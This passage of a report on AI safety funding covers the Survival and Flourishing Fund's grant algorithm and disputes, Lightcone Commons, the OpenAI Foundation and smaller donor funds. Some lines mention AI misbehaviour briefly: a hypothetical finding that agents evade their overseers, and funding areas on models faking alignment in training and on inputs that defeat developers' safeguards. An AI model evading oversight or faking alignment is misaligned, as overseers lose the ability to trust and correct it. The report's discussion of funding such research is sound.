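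The 2023 total appears to leave out $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. Tallinn asked the fund to announce those grants with its own, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The two rounds of 2024 totalled only about $24 million, and it isn't clear where the other $17 million went. Some may have gone through the Initiative Committee, which the fund set up that year to make grants without waiting for applications.

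The fund's most clearly technical round was its 2024 hardware round. The fund put $4.1 million towards "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce limits on how people use the chips. The 2026 rounds that are still undecided cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so they will probably add little to technical safety research.

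### How the S-Process divides the money

The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". For each application, an evaluator draws a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve usually slopes downwards, because the first $100,000 may keep a group open while the tenth $100,000 pays for something it could do without. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values each further dollar spent as that evaluator recommends. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves before the software divides the budget.

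Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been an evaluator four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the participants divide the money by taking turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most.

Suppose a funder has $500,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. They score the first, second and third $100,000 for each of three applicants:

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
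|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 6, 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Testing lab | 8, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 3 |
| Training course | 4, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 1 |

The funder scores each successive $100,000 spent on Ana's advice at 10, 8, 5 and 3, and on Ben's at 9, 6, 4 and 2. The five highest scores are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5. Three of them are Ana's, so she gets $300,000 to allocate and Ben gets $200,000. They then take turns:

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the theory group, which she scored at 10.
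2. Ben gives $100,000 to the testing lab, which he scored at 9.
3. Ana scored the testing lab's first $100,000 at 8, but Ben has just paid for that and she scores the next $100,000 at only 2. She gives a second $100,000 to the theory group.
4. Ben gives a second $100,000 to the testing lab.
5. Ana gives $100,000 to the training course, which she now prefers to a third $100,000 for the theory group.

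The theory group and the testing lab each receive $200,000, and the course receives $100,000. If the software had averaged the scores, the theory group would have received only $100,000, because Ben thinks it is nearly worthless.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately uses a system that generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, as its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two evaluators publicly objected.

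This reduces the chance of missing a good project but increases the chance of funding a bad one. If each of 12 evaluators independently had a 30% chance of recognising a good but unusual project, at least one would recognise it about 99% of the time. But if each had a 5% chance of mistaking a worthless project for a good one, at least one would make that mistake about 46% of the time. Evaluators read each other's notes, which should help them catch some mistakes, and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

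An evaluator might also understate the value of a popular applicant, hoping somebody else will fund it. Mowshowitz acknowledges that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

The fund also runs a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages the other evaluators' curves. Funders can give it a budget like any other evaluator, so some money goes to projects with broad support. FAR AI, a technical nonprofit that also has an AI Safety Fund grant, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way in 2025.

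The curves are also useful to other donors. In the example, a sixth $100,000 would go to Ben, who would give it to the training course. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists real recommendations of this kind, for grants beyond those Tallinn was paying for.

### Speculation grants and matching pledges

A main round takes six to eight months, so the fund also offers faster speculation grants. Manifund reports that around 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in these grants. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

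A speculation grant counts towards whatever the main round later recommends, and the recipient keeps the larger amount. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received a speculation grant of about $434,000 in 2025 and a recommendation of $289,000, so it kept the $434,000.

An applicant also needs one of these grants to be sure of consideration in the main round, although an evaluator can occasionally add an application without one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications its evaluators assessed in past rounds had received one. In practice, a new group has to convince a Speculator before most evaluators will see its proposal.

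In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, which are promises to add money in proportion to what a grantee raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The fund wanted to encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. Applicants choose the matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. To claim all of a $100,000 pledge, a grantee has to raise $50,000 at a rate of $2, or $400,000 at a rate of $0.25.

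The algorithm rates applicants higher if they accept a pledge, because it counts the good that the outside money would do. This makes sense if the pledge attracts new money, but if the donors would have given anyway, the algorithm credits the pledge with donations it didn't cause.

In the 2025 round, 29 organisations had pledges totalling $8.83 million. To claim the full amount, they had to raise about $15.4 million by deadlines, the last of which passed on 30 September 2026. FAR AI had to raise nearly $2.9 million to claim $719,000. Its only unconditional money from the round was a $200,000 speculation grant. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, had $120,000 in unconditional money and $428,000 that depended on its fundraising.

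A large established nonprofit can probably meet such conditions more easily than a new one. The money can also come from a single outside donor, so the pledges reward groups for raising more money but not necessarily for finding more donors. They still give a group a good argument to offer hesitant donors, since a one-to-one match doubles each gift.

### Where the 2025 money went

The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. By one outside count, about 86% was for work on AI. Most of the AI money paid for something other than technical research. The five largest recommendations went to these organisations:

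- the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop ($2.04 million)
- the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million)
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has moved largely from mathematics to public argument and policy ($1.61 million)
- SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous DNA ($1.5 million)
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong ($1.31 million)

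Twelve grants went to groups that mainly do technical safety research, and they total about $4.2 million, or 12% of the round:

| Grantee | Recommended | Part that was a matching pledge | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $719,000 | Broad technical research |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $706,000 | $306,000 | How AI systems and people interact |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | None | Agent foundations |
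| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 | Evaluations of AI agents |
| Timaeus Research | $276,000 | $206,000 | How a model's internal structure forms during training |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | None | Agent foundations |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $244,000 | None | Agent foundations |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | None | Agent foundations |
| James Payor | $202,000 | None | Agent foundations |
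| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | None | Agent foundations |
| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety | $101,000 | $51,000 | Language models |

Another dozen recipients combine technical research with other work. Palisade Research, for example, runs experiments on AI models and uses the results to warn the public. PIBBSS trains researchers and also supports their projects. SecureBio, which built the virology test, does much biosecurity work unrelated to AI. Counting these 12 groups in full brings the total to $10.2 million, or 30%. The true figure is probably near the middle, at about $7 million, though people would classify a few of the groups differently. Seven million dollars is less than a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical research in the same year.

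The fund's money mattered more in agent foundations, theoretical work that mostly fell below Coefficient Giving's funding bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.7 million for six people or groups in this area. Funding a theorist costs far less than funding a lab that runs experiments on large models, so this sum could support a lot of work.

The round had three tracks, and the names are misleading. The Main Track had six evaluators, while the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. Applicants could flag a proposal as relevant to avoiding concentrations of authority (freedom) or helping the disempowered (fairness), but evaluators in any track could support any eligible proposal. A track's total therefore shows who chose the grants and says little about their subjects:

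| Source of recommendations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $1.8 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | $10.40 million |

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were evaluators in the Main Track in 2025. Their track recommended only $46,000 for the institute, and the Freedom Track recommended the other $1.56 million, so the two probably stayed out of the decision. Conflicts of interest like this are hard to avoid when evaluators come from the field they judge.

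### Moskovitz joins in 2026

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, became a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund describes the 2026 round as the fund's first with more than one funder. But the fund referred to "Funders" when it announced its results for the second half of 2023, so there may have been another funder earlier.

The fund published its 2026 recommendations on 30 September. By 15 October, according to Manifund, it had reduced them by about $1.4 million, to $63.13 million for 115 grants. Tallinn was supplying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Tallinn's part was about as large as the whole 2025 round, so Moskovitz's money accounts for the growth.

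The fund had expected the three tracks to recommend $14 million to $28 million altogether. It had planned $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, which ended up with nearly half the round. A track's size depends on how much the funders value its evaluators' advice, so they evidently valued this track's advice far more than the fund had expected.

If technical research received the same share as in 2025, it got between $8 million and $19 million. This estimate is rough because new evaluators and a second funder could easily have changed that share. The fund also tried policies to keep advocacy projects from receiving too much of the money, which may have helped technical applicants.

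### What went wrong in the 2026 round

One Main Track evaluator criticised the fund publicly in *SFF is very suboptimal* while the round was under way. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The software lost some of the evaluator's notes, and the applications were so long that the evaluator read none of them in full. Applicants waited five months from the deadline for a decision, about as long as in the Alignment Project.

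The most serious complaint was about the curves, which determine the size of each grant. An evaluator who draws them wrongly recommends amounts they don't believe in. One experienced evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed some of them after a colleague objected. A commenter, possibly the same evaluator, thought the figure made more sense in context. The critic also suspected that several evaluators had left the settings for matching pledges at their default values.

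Someone on the fund's side replied and corrected some of this. The round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. Evaluators had to skim all of them but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide the work among themselves. The respondent also pointed out that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so some applicants got money long before September.

Even by the fund's own figures, evaluators seem to have too little time. Thirty hours for 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, without allowing for meetings or skimming the other 150. Each of the 12 evaluators helped allocate more than $5 million on average. Mowshowitz has always spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times as much. In 2026, he felt short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants. Both he and the critic thought the fund did more good than harm, and the critic guessed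 its grants achieved over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

A separate dispute arose over which recommendations the fund would carry out. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the S-Process, doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, according to Manifund. Some applications that evaluators had recommended didn't go through.

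The organisation also consulted a panel of nine outside groups about 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms people were still debating. It says the panel's opinions weren't binding and that its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as having a veto. Only four of the nine groups are named, and three of those (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received money from the fund in 2025. Asking grantees to comment on proposals that may compete with their own is questionable, even if the comments are only advice.

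The fund later withdrew one of the recommendations it had announced. On 3 October it said it had learned of public statements by John Wentworth that it found objectionable and contrary to its values, and that the funders wouldn't pay the rest of his grant. He had already received a speculation grant. Any donor may refuse to support someone, but a researcher can't safely hire staff based on a recommendation that the fund may still withdraw.

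### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helped develop the fund's software, announced a second platform based on the S-Process. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) gives a tentative list of funders, totaling about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The other funders listed are two anonymous donors, two individuals, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

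On this platform, evaluators who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose Ana has $300,000 and wants the testing lab to receive $100,000, while Ben has $200,000 and wants it to receive $150,000. Ana pays $60,000 of the first $100,000 and Ben pays $40,000, so neither benefits from waiting for the other to go first. Ben pays the remaining $50,000 himself.

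Habryka dropped several features of the older fund. Lightcone Commons has no tracks and no special formula for matching pledges, and applicants don't need a speculation grant to get equal consideration. Evaluators can skip subjects they know little about, which should help with the shortage of time. The application has four required sections, and individuals can apply without first finding a charity to manage the money. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make, but Habryka can refuse to process one through his own organisations.

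Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes 3%, with discounts for large funders. On $45 million, the evaluators' fees would total at most $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 people now confirmed. The fees pay for work that the older fund's evaluators have struggled to find time for. They also give evaluators a reason to please the largest donors, because an evaluator earns nothing if no funder follows their advice.

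Lightcone Commons had aimed to announce recommendations by about 23 October, but according to Manifund it had published no list of grants by 1 November. It expected the first round to distribute around $45 million. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company whose work isn't technical safety research, said the funders had decided to grant it $275,000.

Lightcone's Corrigibility Research Fund, a small technical programme, is also moving to the platform. It supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. The fund awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and has since paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

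### Many evaluators and two large donors

Having a dozen evaluators partly solves the problem of relying on one grantmaker. A theorist whom Coefficient Giving has rejected needs to convince only one or two of them. The grants to agent foundations suggest that this makes a difference. The evaluators also change from year to year, so an applicant refused in one round may succeed in a later one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 evaluators are less independent of each other than their number suggests. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six evaluators, three of whom served again in 2025. Mowshowitz and Soares have evaluated for both the fund and Lightcone Commons. Most of the evaluators are well known in a small field, so a researcher unknown in that circle may find 12 evaluators no easier to reach than one.

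The evaluators' influence also depends on how much weight the funders give each of them, so an evaluator whom neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz trusts has no money to allocate, however good their judgement. The arrangement is a great advantage to the two funders because they can get several opinions without handing their money over to a permanent staff.

Moskovitz's money may also replace grants he would have made anyway. The critic of the 2026 round thought evaluators gave too little thought to whether his foundation, Good Ventures, would cover a project's costs. If Good Ventures was ready to give the testing lab $200,000, Ben's $200,000 would save the foundation that amount without adding to the lab's budget. A theory group that Good Ventures had declined to support would gain much more.

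Neither platform gives grantees much protection if Tallinn or Moskovitz stops giving. The 2026 round would have been about the size of the 2025 one without Moskovitz, and would have lost more than half its money without Tallinn. Lightcone Commons would also have been without the $10 million Tallinn offered it. The matching pledges are the fund's most direct attempt to deal with this risk, but they help only if grantees find donors other than Tallinn and Moskovitz.

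## The OpenAI Foundation and private donor funds

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give away far more than Tallinn or Moskovitz. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company. In an October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake in the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) valued the Foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion, which made it the largest nonprofit in the United States. That is about ten times McAleese's estimate of Moskovitz's fortune.

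Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which it must sell to fund researchers. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and a listing would make the shares easier to sell. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no minimum payout.

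### Promises and payments

OpenAI made only $7.5 million in grants in 2024, the year before it restructured. The Foundation has since pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. Euronews (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. In March 2026 its board chair, Taylor, set a target of at least $1 billion over the following year, a sum that also covers jobs and community programmes (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

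| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Community nonprofits, 2025 fund | $50 million | $40.5 million announced in December 2025, $9.5 million in June 2026 |
| Community nonprofits, 2026 fund | $50 million | 163 recipients named |
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Announced in April 2026 |
| Health data | Over $125 million | Some recipients named |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Initial commitment |
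| AI resilience | Over $130 million | "Working to finalize" in June 2026 |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Open call for proposals |

According to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund, the Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million by late September 2026. It had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The $1 billion target counts approved agreements, so the Foundation could reach it before paying out most of the money.

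The AI resilience grants are the hardest to check. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, wrote in June that the Foundation would publish them "soon". It had not published a list by 1 November, and none of the ten latest items on its news page on 23 November was one. Some recipients may already have their money, but this can't be confirmed because there is no public breakdown of the $200 million total by programme.

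The Foundation has been much more open about its other grants. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced all 163 recipients of the latest community grants, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described several of the health-data projects. There may be a good reason for the difference, since a biosecurity group might not want to advertise its work and large grants take time to negotiate. But neither reason explains why the Foundation couldn't publish at least the total for each subject.

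### What AI resilience covers

Fortune (2026) reports that Zaremba was one of the few OpenAI co-founders still at the company when he took the job. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought making AI benefit society depended primarily on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical but now sees it as one part of a larger problem. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that Zaremba has been using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guide.

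The programme has four parts:

- Bio-resilience covers the prevention and detection of engineered pandemics, along with defences such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- Cyber-resilience is mainly about protecting important organisations that can't afford good defences against AI-assisted attacks.
- AI model safety covers independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking that models are safe in use, and alignment research.
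- The last part is research on how AI affects young people.

Only model safety is clearly technical AI safety research, though some of the cybersecurity work could also qualify. If the Foundation divided the $130 million equally, model safety would get $32.5 million, close to the roughly $36 million in the whole Alignment Project. The real share could be much larger or smaller. The $25 billion pledge is an even weaker guide to safety funding, because nearly all of it could go to medical research.

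Researchers cannot apply to the Foundation for AI safety funding, so they have to wait for its staff to find them. Manifund could identify only three people on the resilience team, and it expects the Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That would be more than $80 million per team member, compared with about $11 million at Longview Philanthropy on the same kind of estimate. A team this small will probably have to make a few very large grants or rely on other organisations to choose the recipients.

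The Foundation is hiring a programme officer for model safety, among other roles. It also advertised for a director of formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind ARIA's proofs, but has taken the advert down and may have filled the job or dropped the idea. Some of its new staff come from other funders. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, joined in July 2026, and the head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving.

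### Funding research on a company it owns

Like the companies behind the AI Safety Fund, the OpenAI Foundation has a reason to dislike bad news, but nearly its whole endowment depends on the company whose risks its grantees would study. If a study it funded showed that OpenAI's agents often evade their overseers, and the news lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion at the October 2025 valuation. That is ten times its announced AI resilience grants.

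The Foundation's conflict of interest could affect its grants even if nobody suppresses a finding. Programme officers could prefer subjects that don't threaten OpenAI, such as air filters or the safety of other companies' models. Air filters might be an excellent use of money, so an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the conflict had influenced the choice.

By September 2026, nine people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of nonprofits critical of the restructuring, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrasts the Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls a large company but has a fully independent board.

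Taylor replies that the arrangement ties charity to commercial success, because the Foundation can give away more when OpenAI is worth more. This explains where the money comes from, but it also describes the conflict of interest. A better defence is that the Foundation controls OpenAI and can act on what its grantees find. It appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, can only publicise a dangerous flaw that its grantees find in OpenAI's models.

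The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across OpenAI. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the California attorney general's memorandum with the company, as quoted in a comment on Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). The Foundation must also tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's powers. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and he and Christiano attend the company's board only as non-voting observers. Two other members, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, vote on both the Foundation's and the company's boards.

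Christiano joined in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In his statement, he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the board wanted more than reassuring advice. One critic replied that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the critic and Christiano, to behave with less integrity.

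These safeguards deal with OpenAI's products and do much less for the grants. Neither Taylor's note nor Zaremba's essay explains who approves a resilience grant, whether company directors recuse themselves, or whether a grantee can publish without permission. The Foundation could clarify all three points in a short document.

The Foundation's community grants offer some reassurance that grantees can criticize OpenAI. PICO California, a member of the coalition critical of OpenAI, received $450,000 with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and planned to keep campaigning. But OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits in the coalition as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and some of them saw this as intimidation. A technical nonprofit might reasonably be unsure how it would be treated after publishing a result that damaged OpenAI.

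Selling shares would reduce the conflict. The coalition wants the Foundation to diversify anyway, in case the value of AI companies collapses. The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's directors seems to come from special governance rights rather than its 26% stake, so it could probably sell some shares without losing control. Until it does, its money is most useful for work that other funders can check or repeat. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, which came from the company rather than the Foundation, at least went through someone else's selection process.

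### Four private funds

The four private funds below are much smaller, but together they plan to move several hundred million dollars in 2026. The amounts come from Manifund's guide, which mixes the funders' own statements with estimates:

| Fund | Source of money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | Over $60 million | Earlier target of $200 million |
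| Macroscopic | Probably its own assets | $30 million | Up to $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors | No annual total | About $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $15 million | $25 million to $40 million |

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018, and it has since grown. Its staff design a giving strategy and recommend grants for each wealthy donor, and they look for clients who will give at least $1 million a year. It also runs private funds for people giving more than $100,000. Longview mostly finds projects itself but occasionally issues a request for proposals.

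Longview's 2025 figure was more than double its 2024 figure. Longview has also reported a total of over $75 million for 2025, which includes other causes such as nuclear weapons policy. The $200 million target for 2026 appeared in hiring materials that Longview has since removed. In a later job advert, Longview said only that the year would be "substantially bigger".

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, also grew. It was formerly called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures. It makes both grants and for-profit investments and isn't seeking donations, which suggests it mostly spends its own assets. Its staff approach most grantees and don't answer most proposals. Its $100 million ceiling covers all its causes, including animal welfare, so AI safety will receive less than that.

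The Astralis Foundation must have begun by early 2025, because by August 2026 it was describing its first 18 months as over. In those months it raised and spent more than $30 million on more than 15 grantees, or roughly $2 million each. By August it had "mobilized" over $60 million in 2026, which could include pledges as well as payments. It pools donors' money in a fund called Shared Horizons and doesn't take unsolicited requests.

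JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock investment manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. The fund has since grown, and has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time employee. A researcher who needs $100,000 for computing next month may find it more useful than a larger fund that takes six months to decide. It has no open application, so researchers have to attract Zhang's attention, perhaps by posting a proposal on Manifund's website. Zhang also advises Schmidt Sciences on its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which makes the two funders' judgements a little less independent.

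In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Unlike the other four funds, it accepts applications from anyone, on a rolling basis, and aims to respond within 21 days.

### Refusing money from AI companies

Astralis doesn't accept money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funding. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project both take company money, and nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's assets come from one company. Manifund reports no similar rule at Longview, Macroscopic or the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so they may accept donations from the sources Astralis excludes.

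The rule makes most sense for the work Astralis does. Its named grantees include the European team at the Institute for Law & AI, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. It is also considering work on oversight of AI companies. The source of the money matters more for this work than for technical research, since a regulator might distrust advice that OpenAI's employees had paid for. But Astralis, which has the strictest rule of the funds, seems to pay for relatively little technical work.

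Astralis also gives up a lot of potential funding by refusing money from AI company employees, who include many of the people who care most about AI safety and have the most to give. An engineer who worries about her company's products can't give to Astralis, even if she wants to fund the company's critics.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026, it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving's policy grants don't affect the value of anything it owns. The OpenAI Foundation couldn't fully adopt this policy without giving away most of its endowment.

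### How much pays for technical research

Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund together gave about $105 million in 2025, according to Manifund's figures. Manifund's guide lists both an amount and a number of grants for only one part of this, the $1.75 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund in 17 grants. Even if all 17 were for technical research, they would make up less than 2% of the total.

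The real share is almost certainly higher. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, some of which probably do technical work. Macroscopic is interested in cooperation between advanced AI systems, which can involve experiments as well as policy, though its only named AI programme is on governance. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made the clearest technical commitment of the four by helping to pay for the Alignment Project, but the amount isn't public. Among the newer donors, Beckers' foundation has supported Apollo Research, which also has an AI Safety Fund grant.

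It is unclear how much of the three funds' combined $105 million paid for technical research. If a tenth did, they gave about as much to that research as Schmidt Sciences did in its first group of grants. If half did, they gave a third of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical research in 2025. Donor confidentiality reasonably explains some of the secrecy, but a fund can list its grantees without naming its donors, and other funders would then know which projects still needed money.

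### Expected giving from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and employees own shares in the company, and people in philanthropy expect some of them to become large donors. Inside Philanthropy has written about an "Imminent AI Giving Gold Rush", and Heath reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to go public. Some Anthropic employees may already give through Longview or the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but Manifund's guide doesn't identify any grants as theirs.

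Several things have to happen before an employee's shares can fund an experiment. The employee must be able to sell or donate them, which is much easier once a company is public. Many American donors then use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but lets them choose the charities later. The law sets no deadline for that choice, so money can count as donated for years before a researcher receives any of it. The employee may also prefer global health or animal welfare to AI safety, or policy work to technical research.

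The Navigation Fund, the foundation of technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened, and the statement is no longer on the foundation's website.

Still, the expectation is plausible. If a hundred employees gave $1 million each, their donations would match the amount in Macroscopic's plan for 2026. Employees who held Anthropic stock would have the same kind of conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation, but each would decide separately and could end the conflict by selling their shares.

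Most Anthropic employees who donate would need help choosing projects, since few engineers have time to assess grants. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, appointed Joe Huston to oversee the expansion of its advisory service for major philanthropists. Anthropic employees who used that service would bring new money to the field, but Coefficient Giving's staff would choose which projects to recommend.

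## Whether the new funders paid for different research

Most of the new funders chose projects through their own staff or reviewers, unlike donors who rely on Coefficient Giving's advice. They could therefore have backed research that Coefficient Giving neglected. Whether they did depends partly on the year of comparison, because Coefficient Giving changed its priorities sharply between 2024 and 2026.

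### What Coefficient Giving was already funding

In 2024 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent most of its technical safety funding on evaluations and benchmarks. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* (2024) counts $28 million of technical safety grants in the organisation's public database, 68% of it for this work. The author excluded policy grants, categorised the rest mostly by their names, and acknowledges errors. Most of the evaluation grants came from a request for proposals on benchmarks for language models. In one benchmarking grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,052,500 for the Algorithmic Research Group.

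Before the year ended, the author also projected that everything except evaluation would get only $10.8 million that year, down from $62 million in 2022. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives final figures of roughly $25 million for agent benchmarks out of roughly $50 million for technical research, so evaluation took about half and other work got more than twice the projected amount. That is still far less than in 2022, though the 2022 figure includes training and other field-building, which Berger's figure probably leaves out.

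The author worried that all these evaluations would show when dangerous AI systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. This is a fair criticism of the balance, but developers also need measurements to tell whether a safeguard works. According to Berger, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

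The priorities changed in early 2025. In its call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five clusters. The staff starred their favourites and warned that three areas would face a high bar:

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | 5 | 4 | 0 | Finding inputs that make an agent do what its developers tried to prevent |
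| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Models that pretend to be aligned during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to monitor it |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ways to align systems far more capable than people |

The list mostly leaves out tests of dangerous capabilities because the organisation had just opened a separate call for them. It therefore reflects a broader programme and isn't evidence that the organisation had lost interest in evaluation.

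Applicants could ask for $50,000 to $5 million, starting with a 300-word expression of interest. The staff expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas but gave priority to proposals within them. They acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas their grant evaluators knew and wasn't meant to identify the most important research. When one funder dominates a field, this kind of bias puts unfamiliar subjects at a disadvantage even if nobody dislikes them.

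Coefficient Giving credits the call with helping it make more than 200 technical grants in 2025. The grants totalled $157 million, an average of less than $785,000 each. The organisation hasn't said how much of this money went through the call, or how it divided the money among the research areas.

### The grants by field

The next table sorts the grants into seven fields. Robustness covers attacks on models and defences against them. Training methods covers ways to change how a model learns. Theory and proof covers mathematical work on how AI systems behave, including software for proving that they are safe. Oversight covers ways to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. "Other disciplines" means economics, game theory and the social sciences.

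Each project is classified by what it would produce. A physicist's project to develop a new way to train models therefore counts under training, so the column for other disciplines understates how many researchers from those disciplines took part. A test of a model counts as evaluation, but a test of a safety technique counts under that technique. The last column contains projects that fit two fields equally well or fit none.

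The figures are money where the funder published amounts that can be divided by field, and otherwise numbers of projects:

| Funder | Evaluation | Interpretability | Robustness | Training methods | Theory and proof | Oversight | Other disciplines | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $25m | No split | No split | No split | No split | No split | No split | $25m |
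| Coefficient Giving, areas in the 2025 call | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| ARIA, money offered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | £43.1m | 0 | £3.4m | 0 |
| AI Safety Fund, 11 second-round projects | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
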